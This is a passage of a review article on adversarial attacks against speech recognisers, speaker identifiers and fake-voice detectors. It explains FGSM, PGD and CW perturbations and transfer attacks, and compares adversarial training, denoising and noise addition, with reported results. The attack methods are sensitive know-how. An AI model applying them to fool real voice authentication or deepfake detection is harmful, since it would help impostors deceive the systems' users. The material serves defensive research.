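# Adversarial Training, Denoising and Noise Addition as Defences for Speech Models

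## Speech models, the attacks on them and the three defences

Speech models are programs, today almost always neural networks, that take a voice recording and return either the words or the identity of the speaker. Dictation software, voice assistants and telephone identity checks depend on them. Like image classifiers, they can be fooled by very small changes to their input. Someone who can work out how a model reacts to each number in a recording can change those numbers, often too slightly for a listener to notice, and make the model return the wrong words or the wrong person.

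Three defences dominate the research on this weakness. Adversarial training adds such altered recordings to the model's training data. Denoising cleans a recording before the model receives it. Noise addition adds random noise to the recording to mask the alteration. Comparing these defences requires knowing what the models compute, how researchers count the models' errors and how the attacks work.

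### What the models take in and put out

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples. Speech researchers usually work with 16,000 samples per second, each stored as a 16-bit integer, and rescale them to between -1 and 1.

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns recorded speech into text. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes how DeepSpeech, an early neural recogniser, does this. The program splits the waveform into 50 frames per second and summarises the frequencies in each. For every frame, a neural network then outputs a probability for each letter, the space and a blank symbol. A decoder picks a likely sequence, merges repeated symbols and drops the blanks, so that "a, a, b, blank, blank, b" becomes "abb". Newer recognisers such as OpenAI's Whisper generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi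 and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of possible tokens at each step above 50,000. In both designs, anyone who has the model can calculate how changing a given sample of the waveform would change the output probabilities, and the attacks use this calculation.

The usual measure for recognition is the word error rate (WER):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here S, D and I count the substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the reference text. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition* (Joshi, Kataria and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the speaker says "This is the human ASR output" and the recogniser writes "Thus is the real ASR output". Two of the six words are substituted, so the WER is 33%. Insertions raise the numerator but not N, so WER can exceed 100%. If the speaker says "stop now" and the output is "please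 do not stop it now", four insertions over two words give a WER of 200%. Nafez and colleagues measured a WER of 171% for one public recogniser under attack on Portuguese.

Speaker identification decides which of a known set of people is speaking. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, 2021) attacks networks in which an encoder computes features for each frame, a pooling layer condenses them into one vector for the whole recording, and a last layer scores every known speaker. It measures accuracy on a test with 40 speakers. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unattacked recordings, and robust accuracy is accuracy under a stated attack.

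Speaker verification checks whether a speaker is who they claim to be. The system compares a vector from the new recording with one from an earlier recording of the claimed person, and accepts the speaker if the similarity score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine speakers. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the system rejects genuine speakers and accepts impostors at the same rate. For example, if 100 genuine speakers and 100 impostors try a system, it might reject 2 genuine speakers and accept 10 impostors at a threshold of 0.5. If it rejects 5 and accepts 5 at 0.6, the EER is 5%.

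### Measuring a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to a recording x, computed to make a model err. The model receives x' = x + δ. The perturbation limit ε is the largest change allowed to any one sample, in either direction. When samples are scaled from -1 to 1, ε = 0.001 equals about 33 of the 32,768 steps that a 16-bit recording has on each side of zero.

The same ε can be inaudible in loud speech and obvious in a quiet recording. For that reason some papers state the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) instead, in decibels:

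$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P(x)}{P(\delta)}$$

P is the mean of the squared samples. If every sample changes by the full ε, P(δ) is ε². With ε = 0.001, speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05 has an SNR of 34 dB, and speech with one-fifth of that amplitude has an SNR of 20 dB. Nafez and colleagues instead calculate a limit for each recording from a minimum SNR of 27 dB, using ε = √(P(x)/10^2.7). For the louder recording, this gives an ε of about 0.0022.

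### Three standard attacks

Each of the attacks below uses a measure of the model's performance, most often the loss L, which grows as the output gets further from the correct answer y. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the recording to raise it.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for images, does so in a single step:

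$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes as each sample increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down. Multiplying by ε then makes the change to every sample as large as the limit allows.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this with smaller steps:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

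Each round computes the gradient at the current recording and takes a step of size α. The projection Π then moves any sample that differs from its original value by more than ε back to that limit. In Joshi and colleagues' speaker experiments, α was a fifth of ε and the attacks ran for 7 to 100 rounds. Speech papers often call the method BIM, particularly when it starts from the clean recording rather than a random point nearby.

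PGD became the default test largely because of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and it reached nearly the same loss every time. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from images, and the conjecture covers only perturbations within the same size limit.

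The attack that Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed, known as CW, has no fixed ε. It looks for the smallest perturbation that works:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\big(Z_y(x') - \max_{j \neq y} Z_j(x') + \kappa,\; 0\big)$$

The first term is the squared size of the perturbation. In the second, Z is the model's raw score for each possible answer, and f reaches zero once some wrong answer beats the right one by a margin κ. The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. It is chosen by binary search, which raises c after a failed attempt and lowers it after a success. Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack on the speech recogniser DeepSpeech replaced f with the recogniser's training loss on a phrase chosen by the attacker, and lowered a cap on the perturbation's loudness until no solution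 remained. Attacking one recording took about an hour on a single graphics card.

These attacks differ greatly in strength, so FGSM alone is a very easy test of a defence. Joshi and colleagues found that FGSM at ε = 0.001 reduced an undefended speaker identifier's accuracy from 100% to 90.0%. PGD at the same ε reduced it to 2.3%, and CW reduced it to 1.4%.

### Why tiny changes add up

How can a change of a thousandth matter at all? Goodfellow and colleagues answer with the simplest possible model, a linear score w·x, which multiplies each sample by a weight and adds up the results. Take one second of audio, so 16,000 samples, and let every weight have size 0.01. The attacker raises the samples with positive weights by 0.001 and lowers those with negative weights by the same amount. Every sample now pushes the score the same way:

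$$16{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.001 = 0.16$$

Random noise of the same size pushes up on some samples and down on others. The pushes mostly cancel, and what remains grows only with the square root of the number of samples:

$$\sqrt{16{,}000} \times 0.01 \times 0.001 \approx 0.0013$$

The adversarial shift is about 126 times the typical random shift, so a model can cope with hiss and traffic noise but still fail under a far quieter adversarial perturbation.

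The speaker results above show that real networks are not linear. If the loss were linear within the limit, FGSM would already be the best possible attack, and PGD, which repeats it, could do no better. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly and found more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in random directions. However, in Carlini and Wagner's 2016 experiments on images, the target's score rose almost linearly between an image and its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. These findings can both be true if the path has many small bends but a steady overall slope. The arithmetic helps explain why long inputs are vulnerable, but it is a poor guide to how any particular network fails.

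The linear model is misleading about noise, among other things. In that model, adding random noise to an attack leaves the average shift at 0.16, however loud the noise is. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026), which attacks speech language models so that they keep generating output, found that added noise does weaken the attack, but only when the noise is close to the size of the perturbation.

### What the attacker wants and knows

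An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the one the attacker chose, such as a particular sentence from a speech recogniser or a particular person from a speaker identifier. In the formulas for a targeted attack, the desired answer replaces the correct one, and the attacker takes steps that lower the loss instead of raising it.

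It is much easier for an attacker to ruin a transcript than to make the recogniser output a chosen phrase. Joshi and colleagues showed this in 2022 on a recogniser with a WER of 4.5%. Seven rounds of targeted PGD at ε = 0.01 raised its WER to 63.6%, but the output had almost nothing in common with the attacker's phrase. With 500 rounds, WER was 97.8% against the true text and still 40.7% against the attacker's phrase. Attackers can control the output with more effort, at least on older models. Carlini and Wagner got DeepSpeech to produce the exact target phrase in every trial, with a perturbation whose peak was on average 31 dB below that of the speech.

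Untargeted attacks on recognisers can make a whole transcript useless, as they did in Nafez and colleagues' experiments. Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted attacks mostly uninteresting because a misspelt word does little for an attacker. Their reasoning is fair for a single word but less convincing when the whole transcript is useless.

A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including the weights needed to compute gradients. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a black-box attacker as one who has minimal or no knowledge of the model and may be able only to submit inputs and read the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. Without gradients, an attacker can search for a perturbation through repeated queries, or build one on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target. *Did you hear that?* (Alzantot,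 Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) showed early on that attacks can succeed without gradients. Its attack made a speech classifier give the attacker's chosen answer 87% of the time, without knowledge of the classifier's weights or architecture.

Transfer depends heavily on how closely the two models are related. In Joshi and colleagues' speaker tests, ready-made perturbations from a quite different network had no effect, even at a very loud ε of 0.3. Nafez and colleagues studied a case that is probably more common now, where an organisation fine-tunes a public recogniser such as Whisper on its own data and keeps the result private. Perturbations computed on the public original, with no queries to the private model, raised average WER from 16.4% to 92.6% across four recognisers and three languages, so keeping the weights secret gave very little protection.

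An attacker can know the model without knowing the defence. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, and can use techniques that compute gradients through the defence or around it. A non-adaptive attack computes the perturbation as if the defence were absent, so testing with one makes almost any defence look more effective than it is.

### Three meanings of "unknown attack"

Defence papers often promise protection against unknown attacks, and the phrase covers three different things.

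An "unknown" attack can mean one whose method the defender never trained on, as when a model trained on PGD recordings is attacked with CW. Some defences involve no training on attacks at all. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) calls these "non-informed" and includes among them rounding the samples, MP3 compression, averaging neighbouring samples, adding noise and rebuilding the speech with a generative model. Every attack method is unknown to these defences in this sense, so a good result against CW is no more surprising than one against PGD.

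It can also mean a perturbation of unexpected size or kind. The perturbation may just have a larger ε than the defender planned for, but a different kind of perturbation is harder to prepare for. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) used auditory masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter ones close to it, to place the perturbation where listeners could not hear it. They still obtained every full sentence they aimed for. A single cap on all samples describes such a perturbation badly, because it can be large where the speech is loud and must be tiny where the speech is soft.

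Finally, the unknown may be the attacker's knowledge of the defence. Even a PGD attack at a familiar ε becomes a different threat if the attacker has a copy of the denoiser. The attacker may also have only partial knowledge. Nafez and colleagues consider an attacker who knows the defender's training procedure and the public base model but has neither the private weights nor the private data. This attacker uses the same procedure to train a stand-in model on other recordings, then attacks that model.

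### Where the three defences act

In adversarial training, the developer generates adversarial recordings against the model during training and adjusts its weights until its outputs for them are correct. Denoising, also called purification, uses a filter, a codec or a generative network to rebuild the recording and remove the perturbation before the model receives it. Noise addition adds random noise with standard deviation σ, the noise level, to the input during training, in use or both. Its fuller form, randomized smoothing, runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most frequent output, though many speech papers use the name for running it on a single noisy copy.

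Each defence has a known drawback. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) ranks adversarial training as the strongest defence in experiments but notes that it multiplies the compute needed for training. Attackers can bypass purification by computing gradients through it. Smoothing can come with a mathematical guarantee, but it measurably raises WER, and researchers disagree about how to weigh such an increase against robustness.

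Even that ranking depends on the task. For speaker identification under PGD at ε = 0.01, none of the adversarially trained models in Joshi and colleagues' comparison kept more than 39.4% accuracy, while a model trained and run with noise kept 97.7%. For speech recognition under seven rounds of PGD at the same ε, noise alone raised WER slightly, from 63.6% to 65.7%, and adding adversarial fine-tuning lowered it to 40.4%. These results are not directly comparable, because the speaker identifier received noise 200 times as strong. But a speech recogniser has to get every word right and may not tolerate noise that strong.

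The effectiveness of denoisers depends just as much on the attack. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) ran perturbed recordings through standard speech-enhancement models. For two existing kinds of perturbation, WER after enhancement was mostly between 7% and 16%. For the paper's own attack, WER after one of these models was still 96.8% on Whisper and 42.9% on another recogniser. AudioPure, which cleans speech with a diffusion model (a generative network that removes noise step by step), did best, lowering WER to 21.6%, although WER on its worst recording was still 91.7%.

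## The case for adversarial training

A denoiser doesn't make the speech model itself any less vulnerable, so a perturbation that survives the cleaning causes the same failure as it would without a defence. Supporters of adversarial training conclude that developers should change the model, because the fault lies in its strong reaction to differences that human listeners ignore.

Proponents also argue that an adversarially trained model has no separate protective stage for an attacker to circumvent. Joshi and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that white-box attackers can compute gradients straight through a denoiser. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested 22 ways of transforming the input to a speaker recogniser, and most stopped working once the attacker took them into account. Adversarial training puts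 the protection in the model's weights, so a white-box attacker who runs ordinary PGD on the model is already attacking the defence.

### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss low on the recordings as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it low on the worst version of each recording within the perturbation limit:

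$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Here f_θ is the model, and E is the average over training recordings x with correct answers y. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the developer's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with FGSM or PGD. One training step then runs as follows:

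1. Take a batch of recordings with their correct transcripts or speakers.
2. Keep the weights fixed and attack each recording, for example with ten rounds of PGD, to obtain δ.
3. Keep δ fixed and compute the loss on x + δ against the original correct answer, usually together with the loss on the clean recording.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower this loss.

The next batch needs new perturbations, because the weights have moved and the model's weak points have moved with them.

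A short calculation by Nafez and colleagues shows what this does to a model. For small ε, the loss is nearly linear around x, and the worst case is approximately

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x,y) + \varepsilon \,\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_1$$

The last term sums the absolute value of the gradient over all samples, so adversarial training penalises total sensitivity to the input. In the earlier linear example, reducing the weights from 0.01 to 0.002 would cut the largest possible shift from 0.16 to 0.032. Real networks are nonlinear within the perturbation limit, so the formula predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

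### From ordinary noise to deliberate attacks

In an early speech recognition paper, *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018) used adversarial examples to help a recogniser cope with everyday noise rather than attacks. They used FGSM because it needs little computation to find inputs on which the current model is weak. They perturbed the 40 frequency features that described each frame, not the waveform. For every batch, they updated the weights on the original features, computed the FGSM perturbations and updated the weights again on the perturbed copies.

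On Aurora-4, a test of read speech with added noise and changes of microphone, average WER fell from 11.05% to 9.49%. Most of the gain came from recordings with both noise and a different microphone, where WER fell from 18.11% to 14.75%. WER on clean speech rose slightly, from 3.21% to 3.51%. On real recordings from buses, cafés, streets and pedestrian areas, WER fell from 30.55% to 28.82%.

To test whether the benefit came only from more training data, Sun and colleagues replaced the FGSM signs with random ones, in a set-up that also used a second model trained on clean speech as a teacher. WER was 9.70% with no extra examples, 9.48% with random perturbations and 8.50% with adversarial ones. The direction of the perturbation therefore accounted for most of the gain. They did not attack the finished recogniser, so these results are evidence only about noise.

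Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, perturbed the waveform itself and tested against attackers. They trained a small network to tell 251 speakers apart, using 100 hours of audiobook recordings. Each training batch was half clean and half adversarial, with ε = 0.002, which gave an SNR of about 30 dB. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three versions of the network.

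| Training | Clean | FGSM | CW, capped at ε | PGD, 100 rounds | CW, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94 | 25 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| With FGSM | 82 | 20 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| With 10-round PGD | 92 | 73 | 58 | 43 | 9 |

Training with PGD lowered clean accuracy by two points and raised accuracy under the strongest capped attack from zero to 43%. The protection also held against attacks longer than those used in training, with accuracy of about 48% against ten rounds, 45% against 20 and 43% against 100. The last column shows 9% accuracy against an attack without a cap, which can keep enlarging the perturbation until it succeeds. The size of the perturbation it needed would therefore be more informative than the accuracy. Jati and colleagues suspected instead that training on one measure of size does not protect against attacks that use another.

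FGSM training failed. A model can learn to handle the exact points that a single step reaches and remain vulnerable everywhere between them, which would explain the model's score of zero against PGD. This does not explain why it also did worse than the undefended model against FGSM.

Jati and colleagues also tried adding white noise to the training data, at about the same size as the adversarial perturbations. Accuracy under FGSM fell from 25% to 17%, and accuracy under PGD stayed at zero. This is weak evidence against noise as a defence, since the noise that protected a speaker identifier in Joshi and colleagues' 2021 comparison was about a hundred times stronger. But it does show that small random changes cannot replace small adversarial ones in training. *Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training* (2020) later further strengthened the training attack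 by combining several losses to produce more varied perturbations.

### Choosing the size and the number of steps

An attacker can exceed ε if it is too small, but if it is too large, the model must ignore differences it needs to recognise speech. Jati and colleagues used the same value in training and in their main tests, which is the most favourable choice for the defence. Nafez and colleagues trained at an SNR of 22 dB and tested at 27 dB, so their training perturbations had about 1.8 times the amplitude of the test perturbations. Training perturbations need not be subtle because no listener hears them, and the extra size makes up for a training attack of only ten rounds.

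In their 2022 work on recognisers, Joshi and colleagues instead drew a new ε between 0.0001 and 0.02 at random for each attack. They sampled on a logarithmic scale, so about 43% of the values fell below 0.001, another 43% between 0.001 and 0.01, and the rest above 0.01. Sampling uniformly on a linear scale would have put half the values above 0.01 and hardly any below 0.001, where the perturbations are quietest.

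More attack rounds bring the perturbation closer to the true worst case but take more compute. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, measured this trade-off on a fake-voice detector built from Whisper. Such a detector decides whether a recording is a real voice or a synthetic one, so fakes take the place of impostors in its EER. Without adversarial training, the EER on unattacked recordings was 0.95%. One round raised it to 1.02% and added about 25% to the training time. Three rounds gave 0.89% with 70% more training time, five gave 0.87% with 115% more, and ten gave 0.86% with 220% more. These figures measure clean performance, so they do not show how many rounds a defence against strong attacks needs. They do agree with Jati and colleagues' results that a single round can be worse than no adversarial training.

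### Why recognisers are harder to train

Ten seconds of speech at 16 kHz contain 160,000 samples, and an attacker may change every one of them. Each PGD step runs the whole network forwards and backwards over the recording. The transcript is also long, so small error rates add up. If a recogniser under attack gets each token right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets a 30-token sentence entirely right only 74% of the time.

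In practice, errors are often not independent. Whisper uses the tokens it has already produced to choose the next one, so one mistake can cause errors throughout the rest of the transcript. In one of Nafez and colleagues' examples, a Portuguese sentence about a late train was transcribed as a subtitle credit followed by thanks for watching. Recognisers that output letters frame by frame, as DeepSpeech does, make errors that are more localised.

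Joshi and colleagues reported that full adversarial training of a recogniser has trouble converging. A likely reason is that an untrained recogniser must first learn which stretch of sound matches which part of the transcript, and the perturbations disrupt this learning. Sun and colleagues did not have this problem because an older system had already matched every frame to a speech sound. Their network classified one frame at a time from 440 numbers. A speaker identifier is also easier to train because it gives only one answer per recording.

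The usual solution is fine-tuning. Joshi and colleagues trained a recogniser on 960 hours of speech, then continued training it on seven-round PGD examples at a tenth of the original learning rate. They ran the fine-tuned recogniser with a little added noise (σ = 0.001). Under seven rounds of PGD at ε = 0.001, its WER was 5.9%, compared with 25.9% for the undefended recogniser and 10.5% with the noise alone. Clean WER rose only from 4.5% to 4.7%.

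The results at ε = 0.01 are much less encouraging. With 500 rounds of PGD, WER was still 68.8%, though the transcripts were much further from the attacker's chosen phrase, as WER against that phrase rose from 40.7% to 91.1%. FGSM at the same ε produced a higher WER on the fine-tuned recogniser (20.5%) than on the undefended one (11.6%). Joshi and colleagues did not explain this, and they tested on only 100 recordings.

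### Results on current models

Nafez and colleagues tried standard adversarial fine-tuning against their transferred attack on privately fine-tuned recognisers. It cut average WER under attack from 92.6% to 42.8%, while clean WER rose from 16.4% to 20.3%. A transcript with two wrong words in five is still of little use. Training for twice as long hardly helped, with WER under attack falling only from 44.0% to 41.5% for one Whisper model on Polish.

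The paper's explanation is that the standard objective is too broad. It trains the model to resist every perturbation within the limit, but an attacker with only the public model can find only some of them. The paper therefore tests a variant that computes the training perturbations on the fixed public model instead of the model in training. Averaged over nine model-language pairs, this variant reduced WER under the transferred attack from 42.6% with the standard method to 27.3%, and clean WER from 21.2% to 18.9%. It gave weaker protection against an attacker with the private weights, who could raise WER to between 62% and 70%, compared with 54% to 62% under the standard method.

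The full method, TransferBreaker, mixes in perturbations computed from both models' gradients. It also penalises the private model when its internal features for a perturbed recording drift from the public model's features for the clean one. TransferBreaker kept most of the gain against transferred attacks (27.8% over all twelve pairs) and matched the standard method against white-box attacks.

Nafez and colleagues also found the benefit that Sun and colleagues had reported. Adding the babble of other voices to Polish recordings raised WER by 1.2 to 3.9 points for TransferBreaker models and by 3.3 to 10.4 points for ordinary ones. After the training, one recogniser had a higher WER on clean speech (16.8% against 12.2%) but a lower WER in babble (20.7% against 22.6%).

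Cui and colleagues found that adversarial training improved fake-voice detection even on clean recordings. They perturbed only the frequencies between 4 and 8 kHz, where many speech generators leave traces, so that the detector would rely less on these fragile cues. Average clean EER fell from 1.60% to 1.14%. On fakes from generators absent from the training data, it fell from 1.19% to 0.91%, whereas perturbing all frequencies gave 1.15%. Under PGD, the complete system had an EER of 3.8%, compared with 11.4% for the undefended detector, but it also contains another new component, so adversarial training may not account for all of the improvement.

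*Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* (Alavi, 2026) reports more mixed results. The attack he studied passes every fake recording through one short filter, which replaces each sample with a weighted sum of its neighbours and so alters the tone of the voice. This raised a standard detector's EER from 0.5% to 14.0% on a laboratory test, and from 11.0% to 37.2% on recordings collected online. Alavi trained the detector against a bank of eight filters, which he kept updating to fool it. In his preregistered comparison, this halved the laboratory EER under attack to 6.9% but raised the clean EER to 2.6%. With tighter limits on the filters, training reduced the EER under attack on the online recordings to 27.8%, while training with random filters of the same strength left it at 36.7%. Random filters, like Sun and colleagues' random signs, were a poor substitute for worst-case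 examples.

Alavi also trained a detector on one-step additive perturbations, a simpler version of the training on several attacks in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection* (2022). Under the filter attack, the detector's EER on the online recordings was 44.9%, worse than with no defence, although he tried only one setting.

The choice of which saved copy of a model to keep also matters. When Alavi picked the copy that did best on fakes from unfamiliar generators, the ordinary detector's EER under attack on validation data was 18.3%, compared with 47.4% under the usual selection rule. With the same selection, the detector trained on worst-case filters reached 19.5%, and its clean EER was twice that of the ordinary detector. These results come from three training runs on one dataset, but they suggest that careful model selection can sometimes match adversarial training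 with much less effort.

### The cost of training

Adversarial training takes a manageable amount of compute when fine-tuning an existing model, although compute is the standard objection to it. Nafez and colleagues timed one pass through 30 hours of Polish speech on a single consumer graphics card. Ordinary fine-tuning of a Whisper model took 25 minutes, standard adversarial fine-tuning almost three hours and TransferBreaker more than five. A sevenfold increase would be a serious obstacle to training Whisper from scratch on 680,000 hours of audio, but the complete TransferBreaker fine-tuning run of four passes took 20.8 hours.

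Some of the training time is avoidable. TransferBreaker uses two kinds of perturbation but computes only one, chosen at random, at each step. Computing both at every step took 40.5 hours and lowered WER under attack only from 24.2% to 23.8%.

Alavi saved more time by adapting "free" adversarial training, a method from image research. The backward pass that computes how to change the weights also yields the gradient for the perturbation, so one pass can update both. His filters carry over from batch to batch and improve by one small step each time, so they need no inner loop of attack rounds. A pass through the data took 6.9 minutes, compared with 6.7 with random filters and 4.4 for the standard detector. The time saving depends on many recordings sharing the same filter, because a perturbation made for a single recording can't improve this way unless the developer repeats the batch.

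Adversarial training adds compute only during training. The resulting model transcribes a recording as quickly as an undefended model of the same size, while a diffusion denoiser or a vote over many noisy copies adds computation for every recording.

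## The case for denoising the input

The main argument for denoising in *Perceptual-based deep-learning denoiser as a defense against adversarial attacks on ASR systems* (Sreeram, Mehlman and colleagues, 2021) is that it doesn't require changing the speech model. Every recogniser needs its own adversarial training, but a denoiser outputs an ordinary recording, so one denoiser can serve any number of models. A company that can't retrain its recogniser because it rents it from a vendor can still denoise the recordings it sends.

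Supporters also argue that denoising does not require knowledge of the attack. In their 2021 study of speaker identification, Joshi and colleagues chose defences that are not trained on adversarial recordings, because adversarial training generalises poorly to attacks not included in the training. A network that models only clean speech can, in principle, remove anything that doesn't fit, whatever attack produced it.

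Both arguments assume that a program can remove the parts of the input that mislead the model and keep the parts the model needs. The methods differ mainly in which parts they remove.

### Filters and compression

The simplest cleaning methods remove detail that is inessential to the speech, in the hope of removing the perturbation with it. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara et al., 2021) tested five of them on speech recognisers.

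Rounding stores each sample with fewer bits. With 6 bits, the range from -1 to 1 has 64 levels, about 0.031 apart. A perturbation of 0.001 moves only about 3% of samples to a different level, but each of those jumps by a full 0.031, so the average change is still about 0.001. Rounding erases the perturbation only in passages so quiet that every sample becomes zero. Elsewhere it mostly adds its own error, about nine times the size of the perturbation, and so works much like added noise.

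Down-sampling a recording from 16,000 to 6,000 samples per second and then up-sampling it back removes everything above 3,000 Hz, including any part of the perturbation there. Shelf filters only turn down the highest and lowest frequencies, with cut-offs that depend on where the recording's energy lies. Neither method affects a perturbation in the middle frequencies, where most of the speech is.

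The remaining two methods rebuild the waveform from a summary. Mel inversion measures the strength of each frequency in short windows and merges the results into 80 bands, which are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, as in human hearing. It discards the phase (the timing of each frequency's wave), then estimates a new phase and reconstructs the sound. Linear predictive coding (LPC) treats each sample as a weighted sum of the p samples before it plus a remainder:

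$$x(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{p} a_k\, x(n-k) + e(n)$$

The weights a describe the shape of the speaker's vocal tract, and hence the speech sound. With p = 20, twenty weights represent each 25-millisecond window of 400 samples. The program discards the remainder e and feeds random noise through the filter instead. A perturbation survives only if it changes the weights, so the attacker has to alter something close to the speech sounds.

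### WaveGuard's detection results

Hussain and colleagues used these methods to detect attacks, which is easier than repairing the recording. Their system, WaveGuard, transcribes each recording before and after the transformation and flags it if the two transcripts differ by more than a set share of their characters. The transformation should barely change the transcript of ordinary speech, but it tends to change an adversarial one substantially.

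WaveGuard tested 100 recordings with Carlini and Wagner's attack, two attacks by Qin and colleagues (one inaudible, one built to survive playback in a room) and a universal perturbation, which is a single sound that disrupts the transcript of almost any recording. The last column of the table gives results against an attacker who knows the defence and may change each sample by up to 0.015. The figures are percentages of recordings WaveGuard classified correctly, and 50% is no better than guessing.

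| Transformation | Carlini and Wagner | Qin, inaudible | Qin, room playback | Universal | Attacker knows defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down-sampling | 100 | 100 | 100 | 88 | 50 |
| Rounding | 98.5 | 99 | 95 | 88 | 50 |
| Shelf filters | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 86 | 50 |
| Mel inversion | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 95.5 |
| LPC | 100 | 100 | 100 | 83 | 86 |

The choice of transformation mattered a great deal when attackers took the defence into account, but hardly at all when they ignored it. An informed attacker could beat the shelf filters with an average peak change of 0.003, barely more than an undefended recogniser required. Beating Mel inversion required a perturbation of 0.075, which was plainly audible.

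This was a strong result for 2021, but it is now mainly of historical interest. The informed attacks targeted only DeepSpeech, and the attacker had to obtain the same chosen sentence from both versions of the recording. Hussain and colleagues did not test an informed attacker who only wanted to spoil the transcript, although attacks with that aim were the hardest to detect even without the extra knowledge.

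An alarm also leaves the user without a transcript. Hussain and colleagues could often recover the original words by cleaning audio altered by the inaudible attack. Cleaning worked much less often against the attack designed to be played in a room, and the resulting transcript was usually wrong in a new way.

### Compression by rule and by learning

MP3 compression has done badly as a defence in practice, even though it discards sounds that listeners can't hear, which is where an attacker tries to hide the perturbation. Sreeram and colleagues tested it against Kenansville, an attack that deletes the weaker frequency components of a recording without access to the recogniser. At an SNR of 20 dB, WER was 27.7% with no defence and 36.2% with MP3, which also raised clean WER from 9.9% to 13.1%. This was an unfavourable test, because MP3 can hardly restore missing frequencies. Even so, *De-AntiFake*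 (2025), which studies perturbations meant to block voice cloning, describes filtering, compression and smoothing in general as easy to use but not effective.

Neural codecs learn to compress speech. An encoder turns each short stretch of sound into a vector, which the codec replaces with the nearest entry in a fixed list called a codebook. The codec then replaces the remaining error with the nearest entry in a second codebook, and so on, before a decoder rebuilds the sound from the chosen entries. Small changes to the encoder's vector don't affect the rebuilt sound if the nearest entries stay the same.

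Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, compared these codecs with MP3 and Opus, a codec common in internet calls. Under a PGD attack at ε = 0.001 that did not account for the codec, Whisper's WER was 38.5%. MP3 and Opus halved it to about 19%, and the neural codec Mimi lowered it to 8.9%. On wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser that the attack had hurt much less, MP3 did more damage than the attack, raising WER from 10.1% to 17.5%, while Mimi lowered it to 5.2%.

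The number of codebooks also matters, because a codec with too few loses speech and one with too many starts to preserve the perturbation. An intermediate number worked best, but its advantage largely disappeared when Prescott and colleagues used an attack that took the codec into account.

### Learning from pairs of attacked and clean recordings

A developer willing to run attacks can train a network to undo them. Joshi and colleagues did this in their 2022 work on speech recognition. They attacked the recogniser's training recordings in advance, using PGD with 10 to 200 rounds and a range of attack sizes, and paired each attacked recording x′ with its clean original x. Because they generated the attacks before training began, they could use far more rounds than adversarial training usually allows.

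Their denoiser, a network called TasNet, converts overlapping 16-sample pieces of the waveform into 128 numbers each. It then computes a mask, which scales those numbers up or down, and converts the result back into sound. Training adjusts the network until its output x̂ matches x in the following sense:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \left( \frac{\big\||S_m(x)| - |S_m(\hat{x})|\big\|_F}{\big\||S_m(x)|\big\|_F} + \frac{1}{N}\big\|\log|S_m(x)| - \log|S_m(\hat{x})|\big\|_1 \right)$$

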